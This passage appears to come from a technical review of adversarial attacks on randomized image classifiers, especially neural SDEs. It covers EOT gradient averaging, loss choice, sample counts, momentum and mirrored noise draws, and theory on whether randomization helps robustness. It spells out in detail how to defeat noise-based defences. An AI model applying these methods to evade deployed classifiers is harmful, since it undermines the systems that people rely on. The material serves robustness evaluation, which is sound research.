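Averaging the gradients over paths does not give the gradient of the average output when each run outputs a hard class label. In the step-function example from the previous section, the output along any one path is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. Yet the average output has a slope of 4.0 at the boundary when $\sigma=0.1$. An attacker facing a classifier that counts votes across runs should therefore differentiate the underlying scores.

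### Which loss to average

The formula in step 5 averages the losses of separate runs. A defender who averages outputs makes one prediction from all the runs, so the attacker can instead average the outputs and compute a single loss. If $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class on path $i$, the two objectives under cross-entropy are

$$\frac1m\sum_i -\log p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

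Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class probabilities of $p = 0.8$, 0.8 and 0.01 on three paths. The average probability is 0.537, so the averaged prediction is correct. Lowering the third probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 nearly doubles the average of the losses, from 1.68 to 3.22, but the average probability falls only to 0.533 and the prediction stays correct. Lowering one of the other probabilities from 0.8 to 0.6 instead raises the average of the losses only to 1.78, but it reduces the average probability to 0.47 and changes the prediction. An attacker who maximises the average of the losses may therefore direct most of the effort at paths on which the network already misclassifies the image.

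The gradients show the same preference. In the average of the losses, the fooled path has about five times as much weight as either of the others. In the loss of the averaged probability it has about a sixteenth. (These are the weights on the gradient of each path's margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other.)

Sitawarin and colleagues compared four objectives on their random-transformation defence, over a range of step counts and sample sizes. Averaging the cross-entropy losses of individual runs, the usual form of EOT, was the weakest. Cross-entropy on averaged probabilities did better. The two strongest attacks averaged the raw scores, one with cross-entropy and the other with a linear loss, which is the highest average score among the wrong classes minus the average score of the correct class. Averaging scores avoids the tiny gradients that appear when probabilities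 are close to 0 or 1. The linear loss also gives an unbiased gradient from any number of paths, as long as the leading wrong class stays the same. The logarithm of a sample average, by contrast, is biased when $m$ is small.

The defender in that study averaged probabilities, so the best attack objective did not exactly match the defender's rule. An attacker can search with whichever loss works best, as long as the final image is scored by the defender's rule.

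*Attacking Bayes* (2024) objects that targeting the expected prediction is a weaker attack when the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction can then never exceed the average of the losses. But a higher loss does not necessarily mean more errors, as the three-path example shows. The average of the losses is a more natural target when the defender predicts from a single run, since every path then matters separately, although the attacker still gains nothing by raising the loss on a path that is already misclassified.

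### How many paths

Let $\mu$ be the average gradient over all paths and $V$ the mean squared distance between a single-path gradient and $\mu$. Averaging $m$ independent gradients leaves a mean squared error of $V/m$, as Ye and colleagues derive. Write $r = \sqrt V/\|\mu\|$ for the ratio of noise to signal. In an image with thousands of values the error is usually almost at right angles to $\mu$, so the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the true direction is about

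$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/m}}.$$

The table uses $r=5$, so the noise in one gradient is five times as long as the mean gradient. Because PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, the table also gives the fraction of pixels with the correct sign and the fraction of the largest possible loss increase that a small step achieves. These two columns assume Gaussian errors and the same noise ratio for every pixel.

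| Paths per step $m$ | Cosine with true direction | Correct signs | Share of best increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 98% | 95% |

An attacker can estimate $r$ from the cosine between two single-path gradients, which is about $1/(1+r^2)$ if the gradients have similar lengths. Ye and colleagues measured these cosines on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 32 noise draws for each. A network that only adds noise to its input had a mean cosine of 0.43, which implies $r\approx1.2$. Averaging 20 draws would then give a cosine of 0.97 with the true gradient. Their own defence, tested without its final filtering stage, had a mean cosine of 0.00095, which implies $r\approx32$. Their main CIFAR-10 attacks used 20 draws per step, which at that ratio would give a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. Reaching 0.9 would take about 4,500 draws.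 These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the attacks followed a poor estimate of the gradient.

Near-orthogonal gradients can also mean that $\mu$ itself is small, which would favour the defence. For one change that must work across all noise draws, the largest first-order increase in the loss is $\varepsilon\|\mu\|_1$, where $\|\mu\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\mu$. If $\mu$ is small, the loss really is flat near the image, and even a perfect estimate of $\mu$ helps the attacker little there. This argument is only local, though, and an attack of size 8/255 may leave the region where it applies.

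In practice the attacker raises $m$ until robust accuracy stops falling. The number needed varies. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 samples because more gave no significant gain. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which attacks one model to fool others, five samples worked substantially better than one, while ten added little and took much longer. For Ye and colleagues' unfiltered network, accuracy was 74.9% with 5 samples, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, the most they tried, so it was still falling.

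Accuracy can also level off while stronger attacks remain possible. With the filter in place, accuracy under the averaged attack fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% between 5 and 30 samples and levelled off after 10. Ye and colleagues also tried an attack that switched the noise off and ignored the filter when computing gradients. It needed 20 gradients per image instead of 400, and it lowered accuracy to 75.8%, against 79.6% under the averaged attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 75.7%, although with far more runs of the network. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as a warning sign of masking. The gap here is only four points, but it shows that the averaged attack had not found the worst images within the limit.

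When $r$ is very large, doubling $m$ from 5 to 10 may barely change the accuracy under attack because both gradient estimates are poor. At $r=32$, the estimate's cosine with the expected gradient rises only from 0.07 to 0.10. An attacker can check for this by computing two independent $m$-path averages at the same image and measuring the cosine between them. It is about $1/(1+r^2/m)$, so for $r=5$ it is 0.29 with 10 paths and 0.80 with 100. If this cosine is close to zero, a plateau in accuracy is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

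### Where in the attack to average

Defenders have sometimes averaged the results of several attacks instead of averaging at each step of one attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, several of them random. One of these, mixup inference, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the scores over the blends. Its designers had run PGD several times against it and averaged the resulting adversarial images, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. PGD makes progress only if each step has a stable gradient, and averaging several failed attacks usually produces another failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends at every PGD step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

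Restarting from different random points does not replace averaging either. The original evaluation of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, used multiple restarts. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for the naturally trained version and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40% accuracy, so random deletion had made the adversarially trained version less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak to produce worst-case images. The same could happen to a neural SDE trained adversarially with one path per step.

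Averaging gradients will not make an attack work if its objective is wrong. Another of the thirteen defences flags an image as adversarial if noise changes its scores in an unusual way, and its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. EOT on the usual loss had worked poorly against it because the attack pushed the network to abnormally high confidence, which the test detects. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised the attack to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class. When they averaged gradients for that objective, every attack fooled the classifier and the test caught none.

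### When more steps can replace averaging

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether EOT had been necessary in such cases. They reran the original attack code on five defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients, but used only one sample per step and adjusted the step size or the number of steps where needed.

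| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detection | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

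Gao and colleagues attribute this to taking more and smaller steps, but only the last two attacks took more steps than the originals. The attack on input transformations kept its 1,000 steps and made them a hundred times smaller. Against resizing and padding, even 200 steps of the original size were enough. K-winners-take-all, an activation function that keeps only the largest values in a layer, is deterministic, but its loss surface is so jagged that attackers average gradients over noise they add themselves.

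Plain PGD can work here because it implicitly averages gradients across steps. Each step samples a new Brownian path, and if the steps are small, the image barely changes between them, so successive gradients are taken at almost the same point. With $r=5$, the sign of a single-path gradient is right 58% of the time. After 100 small steps at a roughly constant gradient, about 95% of pixels will have moved in the right direction overall.

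For a fixed number of gradients, optimisation theory seems to favour taking more steps over averaging more paths at each step. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a result for smooth, convex problems in which the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + s/\sqrt T$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Averaging $m$ paths at each step replaces $s$ with $s/\sqrt m$. The noise term then depends only on the total number of gradients, $mT$, while the $1/T$ term shrinks only with more steps.

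Gao and colleagues found the opposite when the noise was strong. They attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to ImageNet photographs, aiming to make it predict a chosen wrong class. With 1,000 gradients per image, 100 steps of 10 samples succeeded 40.3% of the time, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one sample. At half the noise level, plain PGD did well if it ran long enough. The signed step is probably part of the reason. The theory assumes that the attacker uses the gradient itself. Taking the sign of each single-path gradient discards its magnitude, and in the skewed example above, the signs point the wrong way however many steps the attacker takes.

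Liu and colleagues describe the attack in their robustness experiments as multi-step PGD. Gao and colleagues' evidence suggests that such an attack on a neural SDE could be strong without explicit averaging if it took many small steps, but weak if it took a few large ones. A test that omits EOT is therefore worth repeating, but the omission doesn't prove that the reported robustness is false.

### Reducing the noise in the gradient

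Sitawarin and colleagues show how much the rest of the attack can matter. They tuned their random-transformation defence to be as robust as possible, then attacked it on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks developed mainly for deterministic networks.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
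| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Tuned attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, AutoAttack made the defence look almost unaffected. Its special mode for random networks was even weaker, leaving accuracy at 88.6%. One reason is that AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance on a random network. Tuning helped much less on CIFAR-10, where PGD with EOT was already within four points of the best attack. The error in measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the defence, and none of these figures transfers directly to a neural SDE.

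The tuned attack combined the linear loss on averaged scores with two other changes. One halves the part of the gradient that flows back through the residual branches, which gives the skip connections more weight. This deliberately makes the gradient slightly wrong, but gradients from different random draws agree better. Like a residual block, an Euler–Maruyama step adds a correction to the existing state, so an attacker can use the same change against a neural SDE.

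The other change is momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each step. With a momentum constant of 0.9 and an image that hardly moves, the running average has a nineteenth of the variance of a single step's gradient. Finding a good constant was difficult, so the attack combined several at once. On Imagenette, this optimiser alone lowered accuracy to 23%. The linear loss and the altered gradient, without momentum, lowered it to 51%, and all three together lowered it to 6%. Accuracy began to level off only after more than a thousand steps, whereas published evaluations commonly use 20.

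Pairing the random draws further reduces the noise in the averaged gradient, with little extra computation. Against k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues averaged 20,000 gradients per step at slightly shifted copies of the image, pairing each shift with its opposite. An attacker on a neural SDE can likewise run each Brownian path $B$ with its mirror image $-B$, which has the same distribution. Take one hidden unit with drift $h$, multiplicative noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and three time steps of 0.1. The derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is the product of three factors $1.1+0.158z$, where each $z$ is a separate standard normal draw, and its mean over all paths is 1.331. Draws of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.1 give 1.595, and the mirrored draws give 1.063. Each is off by about a fifth, but their average is 1.329.

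The errors on mirrored paths cancel because they are nearly proportional to the noise, which has opposite signs on the two paths. If $V$ is the variance of the gradient from one path and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on mirrored paths, the average over a mirrored pair has variance $\tfrac{V}{2}(1+\rho)$, while the average over two independent paths has variance $\tfrac{V}{2}$. Mirroring therefore lowers the variance when $\rho$ is negative and raises it when $\rho$ is positive. If the noise is strong enough to switch many ReLU units on and off, mirroring may cancel little of the error.

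*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that EOT improves the gradient estimate at the current image $x$ but provides no information about the gradient at $x+\delta$. It proposes an attack that also smooths the loss around the image. The added smoothing matters most for neural SDEs with multiplicative or dropout-style noise, because that noise may do little smoothing of its own.

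Some recent evaluations are more cautious. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a random defence with AutoAttack's random mode, PGD at increasing numbers of steps, Square Attack and adversarial images made against another network. It does not treat the AutoAttack result as a worst case. In its PGD tests, which used five noise samples per step, accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100. The attack therefore did not plateau before 100 steps, but the lowest accuracy measured is probably still too high, because more steps might reduce it further.

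*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a different criticism, arguing that EOT is really a transfer attack, built against one network and used on another, because the defender's noise is never the noise the attacker used. In its experiments, the averaged gradient was only slightly better aligned with the gradient for the defender's draw than a gradient from another draw was. Poor alignment is unavoidable when gradients are noisy. With $r=5$, even the exact mean gradient has a cosine of only 0.20 with the gradient of a new path. This low cosine is not a flaw in EOT, because an attacker who must commit to an image before the defender draws the noise cannot know which path the defender will use.

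## What fresh noise at prediction time adds

The gradient along a new Brownian path can point well away from the direction of even a perfectly averaged attack, but that alone does not show that fresh noise protects the network no matter how many paths the attacker samples.

### One set of draws for the attack, another for the prediction

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) turns this idea into a geometric condition. The condition applies to any classifier that averages its output over random draws, including a neural SDE.

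The attacker computes a change $\delta_A$ from one set of draws, $A$. The network then predicts with an independent set, $I$. Let $m_I(x)$ be the margin on the clean image, meaning the averaged score of the correct class minus that of a wrong class. Let $g_I$ be the direction in which this margin falls fastest, with length equal to the rate of the fall, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between $g_I$ and $\delta_A$. If the scores are linear in the image, the attack lowers the margin by $\|g_I\|\,\|\delta_A\|\cos\alpha$. The prediction therefore stays correct exactly when, for every wrong class,

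$$\frac{m_I(x)}{\|g_I\|\cos\alpha} > \|\delta_A\| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \cos\alpha\le 0 .$$

Suppose the margin is 0.6, the gradient has length 2 and the attacker moves the image by 0.5. A perfectly aimed attack lowers the margin by 1.0 and succeeds. An attack 60 degrees off that direction lowers it by only 0.5 and fails. Large margins and short gradients also protect deterministic networks, but only random networks have an angle caused by separate noise draws.

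Real networks are not linear, but on 100 images the condition predicted accuracy well for small changes. A version guaranteed to hold for curved score functions was too loose to help, and the share of images it covered fell towards zero as the attack grew.

Däubener and Fischer tested six networks. Four were small networks for FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two of these, a Bayesian network and an "infinite mixture", had random weights and differed in their training objective, while the other two added Gaussian noise to the input. The last two of the six were wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 that kept dropout switched on at prediction. The main attack took a single gradient step with an $\ell_2$ limit, using between 1 and 1,000 noise draws. More draws made the attack stronger and reduced the angle.

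They then held the attack at 100 draws and varied the number used for the prediction. If fresh noise protected these networks, predictions from a single draw should have resisted the attack best, because they are the noisiest.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 draw | Clean accuracy, 100 draws | Under attack, 1 draw | Under attack, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
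| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0% | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout, probability 0.3 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout, probability 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

Accuracy barely changes across most rows. The largest change is in the infinite mixture, whose accuracy under attack rose once averaging had removed most of its noise. These accuracies are limited evidence of robustness because a one-step attack is weak. In additional tests, 100-step PGD lowered them, though the more variable networks still did better. The comparison of prediction draws used only the one-step attack, so it would be worth repeating with PGD.

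### Why the leftover angle gives no protection on average

Däubener and Fischer nevertheless argue that the advantage of randomness "can be decreased but not fully counterbalanced" if the attacker takes more samples. Even with infinitely many samples, the attacker knows only the mean gradient. The gradient at prediction time is still random, so the angle between the two stays above zero.

That is true of the angle, but the damage depends on the angle and the gradient's length together. Their own calculation of the expected product gives

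$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_I\|\cos\alpha\big] = \mu\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\delta_A}{\|\delta_A\|}\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean gradient over all noise draws. The number of prediction draws doesn't appear on the right-hand side. With enough attack draws, $\delta_A$ lines up with $\mu$ and the product becomes $\|\mu\|$, which is the slope that the attacker would face on the mean classifier.

At the noise ratio of 5 from the previous section, which is also roughly the ratio implied by the gradient measurements for the infinite mixture, a single-path gradient has a cosine of 0.20 with the mean gradient and is about 5.1 times as long. Averaging 100 prediction paths raises the cosine to 0.89 and cuts the length to 1.12 times that of the mean gradient. The product of cosine and relative length is 1 in both cases, so the single-path gradient's greater length offsets its poorer alignment. Däubener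 and Fischer use this cancellation to explain why the number of prediction draws has little effect on robustness, but it also undercuts their claim about the attacker.

The only remaining effect of fresh noise is to make the fall in the margin vary from draw to draw, without changing its expected value. If the margin after the attack is roughly Gaussian across single runs, with mean $M$ and standard deviation $s$, an average of $n$ runs is correct with probability $\Phi(\sqrt n\,M/s)$.

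| Mean margin after attack | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+0.5s$ | 69% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| $-0.5s$ | 31% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A single noisy run classifies the second image correctly 31% of the time and misclassifies the first just as often. If the attack leaves similar numbers of images on either side of the boundary, the gains and losses cancel across the test set. This may well be why most rows in the experiment showed little change. In the infinite mixture, the noise apparently caused more errors than it corrected.

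A strong attack can upset this balance. If it pushed every image to $-0.5s$, the mean classifier would score 0% and a single run 31%. The noise helps here only by making some attacks fail by chance, much as a classifier guessing at random among ten classes keeps 10% accuracy under any attack. The same noise also causes errors on images that would otherwise be classified correctly.

### Robustness that comes from errors

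Gao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which such errors improve a robustness score. Inputs from classes +1 and −1 follow Gaussians with means 1 and −1, respectively, and standard deviation 1. Without a defence, the best classifier takes the sign of the input. The attacker can move an input by up to $\varepsilon$. The defender adds a random shift with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$ before taking the sign.

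This shift hurts accuracy because it puts the centre of class −1 on the boundary. Training on shifted inputs moves the boundary by 1 to compensate. A majority vote over many shifts then removes the remaining randomness and recovers the original classifier. The table follows from their formulas with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$.

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Correct after, among those correct before |
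|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random shift, trained on the noise | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Trained, with majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues use the last column's definition of robust accuracy, which counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure, the least accurate classifier is the most robust. The random shift causes it to misclassify many inputs near the boundary before the attack. Those inputs are the easiest to attack, so excluding them raises its score. When all inputs are counted, the same classifier is right least often after the attack.

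This example has only one dimension, so the attacker always knows the harmful direction and fresh noise cannot mislead them about it.

They prove, for this setting, that robustness falls as the classifier becomes more *invariant* to the noise, meaning that its prediction changes less from draw to draw. They found the same pattern in experiments on Imagenette. They applied either Gaussian noise or up to six random image transformations to the input of a pre-trained network, and took a majority vote over 500 runs. With the transformations, fine-tuning on processed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards.

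Gao and colleagues add random processing to an existing classifier, so perfect invariance restores the undefended classifier. In a neural SDE, by contrast, the drift and diffusion train together from the start, so there may be no earlier classifier to restore. Training with noise may also make the mean classifier smoother. That benefit cannot occur in Gao and colleagues' example because its boundary is a single point, which averaging cannot make smoother.

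Invariance to noise can even help, since in randomized smoothing the certified radius grows as the base classifier labels noisy copies of an image more consistently. The trade-off therefore applies to protection that comes from unstable predictions. It is no reason to expect the averaged prediction of a network trained to tolerate noise to be less robust.

Unstable predictions do hinder some attackers. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that random processing makes attacks harder for someone who can see only the network's outputs and query it only a few times. They found no evidence that it works against an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

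### Repeated attempts

Fresh noise gives an attacker who resubmits an image a new chance each time, so a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Lucas and colleagues measured this effect with randomized smoothing in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. For comparison, they made a deterministic version that used the same noise for every prediction.

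The random and deterministic versions have the same expected accuracy on a single attempt. With repeated attempts, the random version's accuracy fell below the deterministic version's at every vote size tested, including the original method's 100 copies.

Averaging more runs greatly reduces the chance of an error over repeated attempts. In the margin example above, an image at $+0.5s$ has a 31% chance of error on a single run and will almost certainly be misclassified at least once in 20 attempts. The chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is still 69% if each attempt averages ten runs, but falls below 0.001% if each averages 100. Images closer to the boundary need more runs, so no fixed number is enough for every image.

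A defender could instead fix the noise in a neural SDE by storing a set of seeds and averaging over the same Brownian paths for every prediction. An attacker might then learn the seeds and tailor the image to those paths, so the defender needs to know how much less robust the classifier would be with fixed noise.

Fixing the noise in randomized smoothing reduced robustness very little. Lucas and colleagues found that the fixed and random versions reached the same robust accuracy under PGD attacks once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input. Another defence, which adds noise to an image and then refines it with a model of natural images, was almost equally robust with fixed and random noise. However, fixing the noise invalidates the smoothing certificate, because the noise is no longer an independent sample.

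They found a larger difference for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Alternating between three was enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise. An attacker who knew the three patterns could average over them exactly, so the gap between 67% and 88% may reflect a weakness of the attack more than protection from unlimited fresh noise.

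*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect that fixed noise can work. For classifiers that add noise to the input, it proves that a deterministic classifier built from enough fixed draws has, with high probability, an adversarial loss close to that of the random one. The number of draws required grows with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from, and may still be large. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to eight levels either way, there are $17^{3072}$ possible changes, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700. The proof gives no guarantee for the much smaller numbers of draws that sufficed in the experiments.

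### Three ways to score a random classifier

Researchers can score an altered image by the chance that one draw classifies it correctly, by whether the averaged output gives the correct class, or by whether many draws are all correct. These rules can give very different results for the same attack. The table shows the results for three images, using the earlier Gaussian margins.

| Mean margin after attack | One draw | Average over all draws | All 20 draws correct |
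|---|---|---|---|
| $+3s$ | 99.9% | correct | 97% |
| $+0.5s$ | 69% | correct | 0.1% |
| $-0.5s$ | 31% | wrong | 0% |
| Robust accuracy | 67% | 67% | 32% |

Single-draw scoring is appropriate when the defender runs the network once and the attacker gets one attempt. The strictest rule suits cases where the attacker can keep trying. Scoring the average over paths makes sense when the defender can run enough of them to make the prediction stable.

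Hill and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation must score the averaged classifier. Their own defence refines images with a long random process. For many images, the predicted class varied when they averaged about 10 draws but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. Researchers commonly average between 1 and 30 draws, so they may count an image as adversarial when an unlucky draw caused the error.

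The problem is worse if the attack checks for success after every step. Suppose the image never becomes adversarial for the mean classifier, but each check has a 1% chance of an accidental error. After 100 checks, the attack has a 63% chance of reporting a success. The test is then in effect using the strictest scoring rule, even if the researcher meant to test the average. Hill and colleagues therefore count an attack only if it succeeds against an accurate estimate of the average.

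This is the right test of whether noise has produced a more robust function, but it is less informative about a system that uses fewer draws. A company that runs a neural SDE with ten paths cannot claim the robust accuracy of an average over 150, because the smaller average will misclassify some images that the larger one gets right. Its evaluation should draw ten fresh paths for each prediction and state how many attempts the attacker gets.

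### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

The experiments so far compare particular networks. Theorists have asked whether choosing a classifier at random can ever do better than the best fixed choice.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that randomisation can improve robustness in a two-class game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks one of two classifiers at random for each prediction, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier was picked. To build the pair, the defender starts with any deterministic classifier, finds the attacker's best response, and builds a second classifier that does best against that attack. The defender then uses the second classifier a small part of the time. Attacks on one classifier tend to fail on the other. The proof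 assumes that the attacker does not randomise and is penalised either for each image altered or for the size of the changes.

One defense tested on CIFAR-10 combined an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first, and picked the second at random 20% of the time. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 42% to 55%. The attack used the exact expected loss over both networks, so it had no sampling error.

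In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) nevertheless found that the gain disappeared under a stronger attack. They trained such pairs themselves and attacked them with an algorithm that targets the networks one at a time and keeps each new change only if it does not raise the pair's expected accuracy. For one architecture, the pair's accuracy was 61.1% under PGD with averaged gradients but 40.7% under the new attack. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7%, and using it every time was the best policy.

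An attack that follows the averaged gradient can fail when the network makes its prediction from one random draw. Suppose the clean input is at the origin of a plane. Classifier 1 is wrong when the first coordinate exceeds 1, classifier 2 is wrong when the second exceeds 1, and the defender picks between them with equal probability. The attacker can move the input a distance of 1.2. Moving that far along either axis makes one classifier wrong, so the attack succeeds half the time. The averaged gradient points along the diagonal, where a move of 1.2 raises each coordinate by only 0.85 and makes neither classifier wrong. PGD with averaged gradients would therefore give a robust accuracy of 100%, although the true figure is 50%.

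In the same example, either classifier alone has 0% robust accuracy, because the attacker can always fool it. Choosing between the two at random raises this to 50%, since no single change fools both. Averaging their scores, which is deterministic, raises it to 100%. The average's decision boundary is the line where the coordinates sum to 2, which is 1.41 from the origin, and the attacker can't reach it.

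Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn both observations into theorems. They define the adversarial risk $R$ as the expected error under the best attack. For a random mixture of classifiers,

$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average } R \text{ of its members} - \text{expected matching penny gap}.$$

The matching penny gap at an image is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool using a separate change for each, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. In the example it is $1-0.5=0.5$. A mixture beats its best member only if this gap exceeds the members' average risk minus the best member's risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag's pairs evidently did not meet this condition, because the second network was much weaker than the first.

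The other theorem covers all random classifiers with two classes, including those with noise on the input or the weights. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns $x$ to class 1. Choosing a threshold $t$ and predicting class 1 whenever $h(x)>t$ gives a deterministic classifier. The random classifier's risk is at least the average risk of these deterministic classifiers over all thresholds between 0 and 1. At least one of them must do as well as that average, so it is at least as robust as the random classifier. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best threshold is one half, so an ordinary majority vote may still do worse than a random draw.

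The theorem fails with more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a counterexample, and a triangle shows why. Suppose three inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose sides are twice the attack limit. The attacker can move each input to the midpoint of either adjacent side, so inputs from two classes can reach each midpoint. A deterministic classifier has to give each midpoint a single class. It protects an input only if both adjacent midpoints have that input's class, which can be true for at most one of the three, so its robust accuracy is at most 33%. A random classifier can choose between the two possible classes at each midpoint with equal probability, which gives every input a 50% chance of being classified correctly under attack.

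In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to find that randomisation can be crucial to robustness in problems with more than two classes. Better training may also help in practice. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) derive conditions under which random ensembles are useful, and develop a training method that they report is effective against strong $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

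These results give limited support to neural SDEs. Each Brownian path defines one deterministic classifier, so a neural SDE that predicted from a single random path would be a random mixture of the kind the theorems cover. But Liu and colleagues' classifier averages over paths, and with enough paths it is practically deterministic. The triangle also requires inputs of different classes to lie within twice the attack limit of each other. If all classes are further apart than that, a perfectly robust deterministic classifier exists, though training may not find it.

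Even in the triangle, randomness helps only against a single attempt. If the attacker can submit the same image twice, the random classifier gets both predictions right 25% of the time, while the best deterministic classifier still protects one corner in three.

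## Measured robustness of noisy classifiers

Theory does not establish how much robustness a trained noisy network has, so the claim that noise adds robustness depends on measurements. The better-supported gains all come from networks that also had adversarial training. The evidence that noise helps under natural training is weak, although noise would be most useful there because adversarial training is slow.

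### Natural training and ordinary damage

Liu and colleagues trained their networks only on undamaged photographs, then tested them on images with non-adversarial damage, such as motion blur, fog and Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. The table compares their neural ODE with the neural SDE that uses dropout-style noise and averages several runs per prediction.

| CIFAR-10 images | Neural ODE | Neural SDE | Lead in points |
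|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 81.63% | 84.55% | 2.9 |
| Level 1 (mildest) | 75.89% | 79.07% | 3.2 |
| Level 3 | 66.52% | 69.74% | 3.2 |
| Level 5 (most severe) | 53.02% | 55.99% | 3.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy network's lead over the neural ODE hardly changes as the damage gets worse. The most severe damage lowers each network's accuracy by about 28.6 points, so the noise made the classifier more accurate overall but did not make it lose accuracy more slowly. On Tiny-ImageNet, the noisy network led by 2.6 points on undamaged images but trailed by 0.4 at level 5. The CIFAR-10 lead also depends on keeping the noise on during prediction. With the noise off, the same network scored 53.81% at level 5, less than a point above the neural ODE.

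If the lead on damaged images is mostly the clean lead carried over, anything that shrinks the clean lead should shrink it too. Oganesyan and colleagues found that additive noise raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.0% to 87.0% without data augmentation. With augmentation, the neural ODE scored 90.9% and the neural SDE 91.0%. They chose the noise level that performed best on held-out images, which fell from 0.79 without augmentation to 0.2 with it. Augmentation seems to do the same job as the noise more effectively. They ran no attacks, so their results don't show whether augmentation would also remove a lead under attack.

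### The original attack on the neural SDE

Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the size of adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, another set of photographs. The curves for multiplicative and dropout-style noise lie above the neural ODE's, and the curve for dropout-style noise is highest. They plotted no curve for additive noise and gave no table of values. Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 must again come from higher accuracy on clean images, where the dropout-style network is nearly three points ahead.

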